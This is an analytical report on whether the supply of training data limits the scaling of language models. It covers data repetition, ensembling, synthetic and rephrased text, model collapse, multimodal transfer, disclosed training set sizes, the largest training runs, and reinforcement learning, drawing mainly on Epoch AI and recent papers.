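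If the gain from repetition is threefold instead of fivefold, the text-only limit falls from 7.5e28 to 2.7e28 FLOP. More passes would not recover the difference, because Chai and Xiong found that prediction error on a fixed amount of distinct text was lowest at about a threefold gain. Beyond that point, adding compute made the models they could test worse, whether it went to more passes or more parameters. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher error.

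Overtrained models tolerate more repetition. At 300 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens kept half their value until about the tenth pass, and ten passes were worth about as much as one pass over 5.5 times as much unique data. Epoch AI's fivefold gain from repetition is reasonable for models trained this way, although overtraining lowers the compute limit for other reasons.

When the amount of text is fixed, the best number of passes over it falls as models grow. With 1 billion distinct tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 for general web text. Developers who keep enlarging their models after they run out of web text will be working with a fixed amount, so they can't count on the full benefit of both larger models and more passes.

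The value of repeating data also depends on the type of data and the order in which it is repeated. Computer code could usefully be repeated fewer times than books, and repeating each portion of the data several times in a row worked much worse than going through the whole collection before repeating any of it.

These numbers differ from the 2023 results partly because prediction error falls slowly as data is added, so a small difference in error corresponds to a large difference in equivalent tokens. Chai and Xiong also trained without weight decay. Other researchers have found that weight decay makes repeating data less harmful, so Chai and Xiong's estimates may be too low for a developer who tunes it. Their main experiments used at most about 110 billion distinct tokens, while the stock is hundreds of trillions.

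### Methods that need less data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can become on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They began with 200 million tokens and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With standard settings, adding more parameters or more passes over the text eventually made the models worse. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it, results kept improving as models grew.

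Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is known as ensembling. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard method would have done on 3.75 times as much text. By extrapolation, they estimated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would raise this to 5.17 times. The standard method already included repeated passes over the text, so this gain is in addition to any from repetition. The advantage held at up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they predicted that it would persist with more.

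If a 3.75-fold saving in data held at the frontier, the compute limit set by data would rise about 14-fold. But the five-model ensemble behind that saving took roughly 10,000 times the compute of a Chinchilla-optimal run on 200 million tokens, assuming the 16 passes per model that the method implies. Applying the same multiple to all the text on the indexed web would require around 8e32 FLOP, far beyond Epoch AI's limits for power, chips and latency. A single well-tuned model of 1.4 billion parameters achieved a smaller saving, about 2.1-fold, with roughly a tenth of the ensemble's compute.

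Other ways to get more from the same data take less compute. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, doubling the weight decay raised a model's score after ten passes over the same text from 0.489 to 0.523, closing more than half the gap to a single pass over fresh text, with no extra compute. Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million parameters on the original data mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight models, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

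Published results may well understate what developers could achieve. Kim and colleagues point out that much earlier research assumed an unlimited supply of fresh text, so researchers had little reason to look for methods that save it. They got their own gains from well-established techniques and from changing a setting that others had mostly left at its default. Leading developers also disclose little about how they prepare their data and may have found better methods privately.

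Villalobos and colleagues cited an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If developers kept to 20 tokens per parameter, the data needed would also fall, by a factor of about 1.6 a year. It is unknown how much of the progress comes from using data better, and Villalobos and colleagues said only that it might be enough to make up for the stock running out.

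The argument is a reason to treat the data limit as soft, but it doesn't provide a new estimate of that limit. The best measured savings come from training sets at least 300,000 times smaller than the indexed web.

### Whether other media can replace text

Developers include images in training data so that models learn to recognise what is in them. But images can relieve a shortage of text only if they also make a model better at language and reasoning. Epoch AI's rate of 22 tokens per image reflects how compactly software can encode a picture, not how much the picture teaches a model about anything expressed in words.

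Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether computer code can replace text. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replaced part of the ordinary text with Python code, and measured performance on 19 language tasks. Performance did not deteriorate when code made up as much as half of the data, and scores on two tasks, one of which required reasoning, jumped as soon as they added code. Beyond half, performance on language tasks dropped quickly. Code can therefore replace text up to a point, but public code amounts to only a few trillion words, which is too little to matter much here.

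The evidence for images and sound is more limited. Villalobos and colleagues cite Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), who found some synergy between text and several other kinds of data when they trained models on equal parts text and one other kind. Epoch AI cites a similar result for speech, in which models trained on both speech and text outperformed models trained on only one, and says the benefit may grow with scale. But it calls research on such transfer scarce and draws no firm conclusion. Villalobos and colleagues call for scaling experiments to measure how far one kind of data can substitute for another.

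Experience with very large vision models was also limited. In 2024, the vision-only model trained with the most compute in Epoch AI's database had used 4e23 FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading language models. Transcribed speech is text, so it doesn't raise the question of transfer, but it would add only a few trillion tokens.

A large volume of other data means little without evidence of transfer. Villalobos and colleagues mention a forecast that genetic research would produce 2 to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. Epoch AI judged that most of this data is redundant, since at most 0.4% of the human genome varies between people, and put the distinct content of biological sequence databases at tens of trillions of tokens. Even those tokens would help a language model only if training on genetic data improved its use of language.

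However, reaching the trend requires only modest transfer. On Epoch AI's central figures for 2030, text alone would support a run of 1.7e29 FLOP, and text with images and video at their full counted value would support about 6e29. If visual data were worth only a tenth of its counted value for language, the limit would be 2e29 FLOP, the size of run the trend requires.

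## Synthetic data and what developers have trained on since 2024

Epoch AI's range of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP is based only on data that people have produced. AI models can also write training data, and Epoch AI expected this synthetic data to help developers overcome a shortage. It left synthetic data out of the range because research was at an early stage and the evidence was mixed. If models could generate good training data in every field, a developer short of text could make more, and the supply of data would depend on how much compute the developer had.

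### Generating data and checking it

The argument for synthetic data is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A developer can run a program against automatic tests or check a mathematical solution for errors in logic or arithmetic. The developer can therefore have a model write many solutions to each problem, keep those that pass, and train the next model on them. The selected solutions are better than the model's usual output, so they can help train a successor that is better than the model that wrote them. DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed the best human players of several board games by learning only from games against itself, in which the rules of each game determined the winner.

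Epoch AI thought the principle might extend further, since judging whether a story is coherent or a research paper is sound is usually easier than writing one, and language models can be used as judges. This part of the argument is weaker because an imperfect judge lets through some text that only looks good. Epoch AI expected that generating more candidates would then bring diminishing returns.

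### What a generated training set would cost

Epoch AI's cost estimate concerns a developer who uses an existing model to write all the training data for a new one, which will have ten times the training compute. Suppose the existing model has N parameters. Producing a token normally takes about 2N FLOP. The developer spends ten times as much, for instance by having the model reason step by step, to raise the quality of the text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the training compute has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters. The costs per token are then:

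generation: 10 × 2N = 20N FLOP

training: 6 × 3.2N ≈ 19N FLOP

Generating synthetic data takes about as much compute as training on it, so a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 4e29 FLOP in total. That is within Epoch AI's ranges for the compute that power and chip supplies would each allow.

The estimate assumes that using ten times as much compute to generate text improves the text as much as using ten times as much compute to train the model would. Epoch AI based this on its earlier finding about step-by-step reasoning. The assumption is more plausible for problems a model can reason through than for facts, because a model can't work out most facts it never learned.

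The result also depends on how much of the generated text the developer keeps and how many times the new model trains on it. If the developer keeps one output in ten, generation takes 200N of compute per usable token, and the total is more than eleven times the compute needed for training alone. If the developer keeps everything and makes four passes over it, generation adds about a quarter to the training compute. Epoch AI cited AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, as a precedent for using large amounts of compute to generate data. DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games for the system as to train the underlying model.

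A 2e29 FLOP training run would need 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts OpenAI's output in early 2024 at about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. At that rate, generating enough tokens for the run would take more than 22 years, though usage has grown since.

Developers already budget for some of this spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list synthetic data among the costs companies incur before a final run. A forecast based only on the FLOP of final runs excludes this spending.

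### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic data is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models get steadily worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model with 125 million parameters on text from an earlier version of itself, and repeated this over several generations. The models became worse at predicting human text, and rare content tended to disappear first. The damage was minor when they kept 10% of the original human text in each round.

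Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared adding generated text to the existing training data with replacing that data. Errors grew with each generation of models when the data was replaced, but the models avoided collapse when each generation trained on the original human data plus everything generated since. The researchers found the same pattern in models of images and molecules. They also proved for a simple statistical model that, when data accumulates, the error stays below a fixed bound no matter how many generations follow.

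Adding synthetic data to existing data is closer to what developers do, since they still have old copies of the web. But these experiments used small models, and they show only that synthetic data doesn't have to harm models. It can raise the data limit only if models also learn something from it.

Developers still try to avoid training on AI text that they did not generate themselves. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. Such filters matter more now that about a quarter of web pages contain AI text.

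### Experiments with rewritten text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), trained more than 1,000 language models on natural web text, web text that a model had rephrased, textbooks that a model had generated, and mixtures of these. Models learned no faster from rephrased text alone than from natural text. But with larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. The best share of rephrased text varied with model and dataset size, and settled at around 30%.

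Models trained only on generated textbooks had notably higher errors in many subject areas, and mixtures that included these textbooks showed patterns that researchers associate with model collapse.

If rephrased text can make up only a third of a training set, it adds 50% to the volume of natural text. That raises the compute limit by a factor of 2.25, as much as Epoch AI expects from the growth of the web by 2030. The faster learning is potentially a larger benefit, because it would reduce the data needed for a given level of performance. It is uncertain whether this would hold for frontier models, because the study used an average of about 100 hours of GPU time per model.

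Rephrasing also takes much less compute than Epoch AI's scheme. Kang and colleagues found that generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text. An 8-billion-parameter generator uses about 16 billion FLOP per token, less than 1% of what it takes to train a 405-billion-parameter model on that token. A study by DatologyAI, which sells data curation, also supports rewriting. Models in the study learned up to 7.7 times faster from the company's partly synthetic dataset than from open web data.

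A test by the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared rewriting with repetition. In *Kimi K2* (2025), its developers took a set of factual texts and trained an early version of the model on them in three ways, then measured how many factual questions it answered correctly:

- Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8%.
- Ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%.
- One pass over each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%.

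About 70% of the improvement came from rewriting the text once, and 30% from having ten different versions. Rewriting therefore seems to help mainly by making text easier to learn from rather than by adding to the supply. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model, reports that the developers also rewrote mathematical texts in the style of study notes.

Better selection of existing text has also been an important source of progress, but there is a limit to how much it can add. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports small experiments that combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the datasets were different selections from Common Crawl,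 so these gains came from making better use of a finite stock of text. The experiments did not test whether synthetic data can enlarge that stock.

### Training sets that developers have disclosed

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish the size of their training sets. DeepSeek trained the larger version of V4 on 33 trillion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion that Kili Technology gives for V3. The Chinese company Z.ai used 23 trillion tokens for GLM-4.5 and 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, according to the *GLM-5* model card. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, including synthetic data. To make *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI trained K2 on about 15 trillion additional tokens of mixed text and images.

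The compute figures below follow from the 6 × N × D formula, using active parameters.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 | 3.8e25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 | 3.3e24 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 10,900 | 1,180 | 7e23 |
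| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 16 | 3.0e24 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 23 trillion | 720 | 65 | 4.4e24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 30.5 trillion | 950 | 31 | 5.9e24 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 710 | 38 | 6.8e24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 113 | 2.5e24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 | 9.7e24 |

The largest training set in the table more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, then stopped growing. On Villalobos and colleagues' trend of 2.4 times a year, datasets would have grown from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 86 trillion in 2026. The disclosed sets are well under half that size and equal to about 7% of the text on the indexed web. They also include synthetic text and repeated passes, so the amount of distinct human text is even smaller.

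This does not show that developers have run short of text. Most of these companies have much less compute than the leading American ones. Training sets may also be about to grow again. In July, Kimi (2026) released K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At K2's ratio of tokens to total parameters, K3 would be trained on about 43 trillion tokens.

The table supports the concern about sparse models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used twice as much data as Llama 3.1 and a quarter of the compute. At its ratio of 670 tokens per active parameter, the 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web would support a run of about 2.2e27 FLOP, far below the 7.5e28 that the Chinchilla rule gives. Counting total parameters instead, though, several of the largest models are close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

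Developers rarely state how much of their data is synthetic. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation for 41 releases with open weights or fully open development. Of the 27 that were only open-weight, 23 disclosed the size of their training data, but none adequately broke it down by subject area. Disclosure often declines over time. DeepSeek, for example, met six of the paper's 24 criteria with its early models and three with its latest.

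A few developers publish more about their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models unrelated to Kimi, lists 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text and about 16 terabytes of other material, such as worked reasoning, games and rewritten documents. Three-quarters of the released data is therefore not ordinary web text, although file sizes don't show how often the models trained on each part. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, describes synthetic data that stronger open models helped to generate. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists how many times the model trained on each source.

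### The largest runs

The leading closed developers disclose little about their data, so estimates of their training runs are less certain. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores. By its count, the first model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

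The largest known training run as of September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5e26 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from 5e25 FLOP in 2024 would give 2e26 in 2025 and 8e26 in 2026. Grok 4 was above that trend when it appeared, but the record has since fallen slightly below it. Undisclosed runs may be larger.

If all of Grok 4's compute had gone into learning from text, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, or 91 trillion with fivefold overtraining. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the text on the indexed web. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it much better than smaller rivals.

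Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, compared with fourfold in the 2024 report. At that pace, starting from Grok 4, the largest training runs would pass the text-only limit of 7.5e28 FLOP in the second half of 2028 and reach 2e29 FLOP in 2029.

### Reinforcement learning as a source of data

A growing part of training is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rather than prediction of existing text. A developer gives a model a problem, and the model writes many attempts at solving it. An automatic check, such as a test of whether a program works, scores each attempt, and training then makes the successful kinds more likely. The developer supplies only the problems and the checks, since the model writes the training data itself.

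Training a model on its own checked attempts needs very little human data for the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 started from tens of millions of tokens of human-generated problems and answers, and produced trillions of tokens during training. If a model with N parameters trains on every attempt, each token takes about 8N FLOP (2N to generate it and 6N to train on it), plus the compute for running the checks. Moonshot AI used this approach for K2, training it in both real and simulated environments after its initial training.

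A model learns less from trillions of generated tokens than from trillions of human-written ones. A pass-or-fail check gives the model one piece of information about a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens, whereas the model can learn from every token of human text. Reinforcement learning can therefore use a lot of compute without a similarly large stock of human text, but it doesn't replace the broad knowledge a model gets from such text.

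It is also uncertain how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it already knows. Epoch AI cites an early study by Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but that the original models could solve as many problems or more when allowed many attempts. Epoch AI treats the question as open because checks and simulated environments can supply information the model lacked. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes much of AI's overall progress over the past two years to reinforcement learning.

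### Epoch AI's view in *AI in 2030*

By September 2025, Epoch AI had become more confident that data would not stop scaling. It found that the training sets of leading language models had been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, they would grow from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 500 trillion around the start of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that the largest runs could use up public human text before 2030, especially with overtraining. It also expected human data to grow more slowly as developers moved compute towards reinforcement learning, which fits the levelling-off in the disclosed figures.

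Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that data as a whole would not run out by 2030, provided either synthetic or multimodal data proves useful enough. It estimated that images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold or more, up from threefold in its 2024 summary. Given its 2024 counts, a tenfold increase requires each image or second of video to be worth about 225 text tokens, ten times the earlier central value. The higher estimate therefore seems to come more from a different way of converting images into tokens than from the discovery of new data.

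The benefit to language is still uncertain. Moonshot AI found that after K2.5 had learned from text and images together, further training on text alone was enough to bring out its visual reasoning. This is evidence that skills carry over from text to images, but easing a text shortage requires skills to carry over from images to text.

Epoch AI has kept updating its figures on chips, data centres and training compute, but its list of scaling research through November 2026 includes no new estimate of the data stock.
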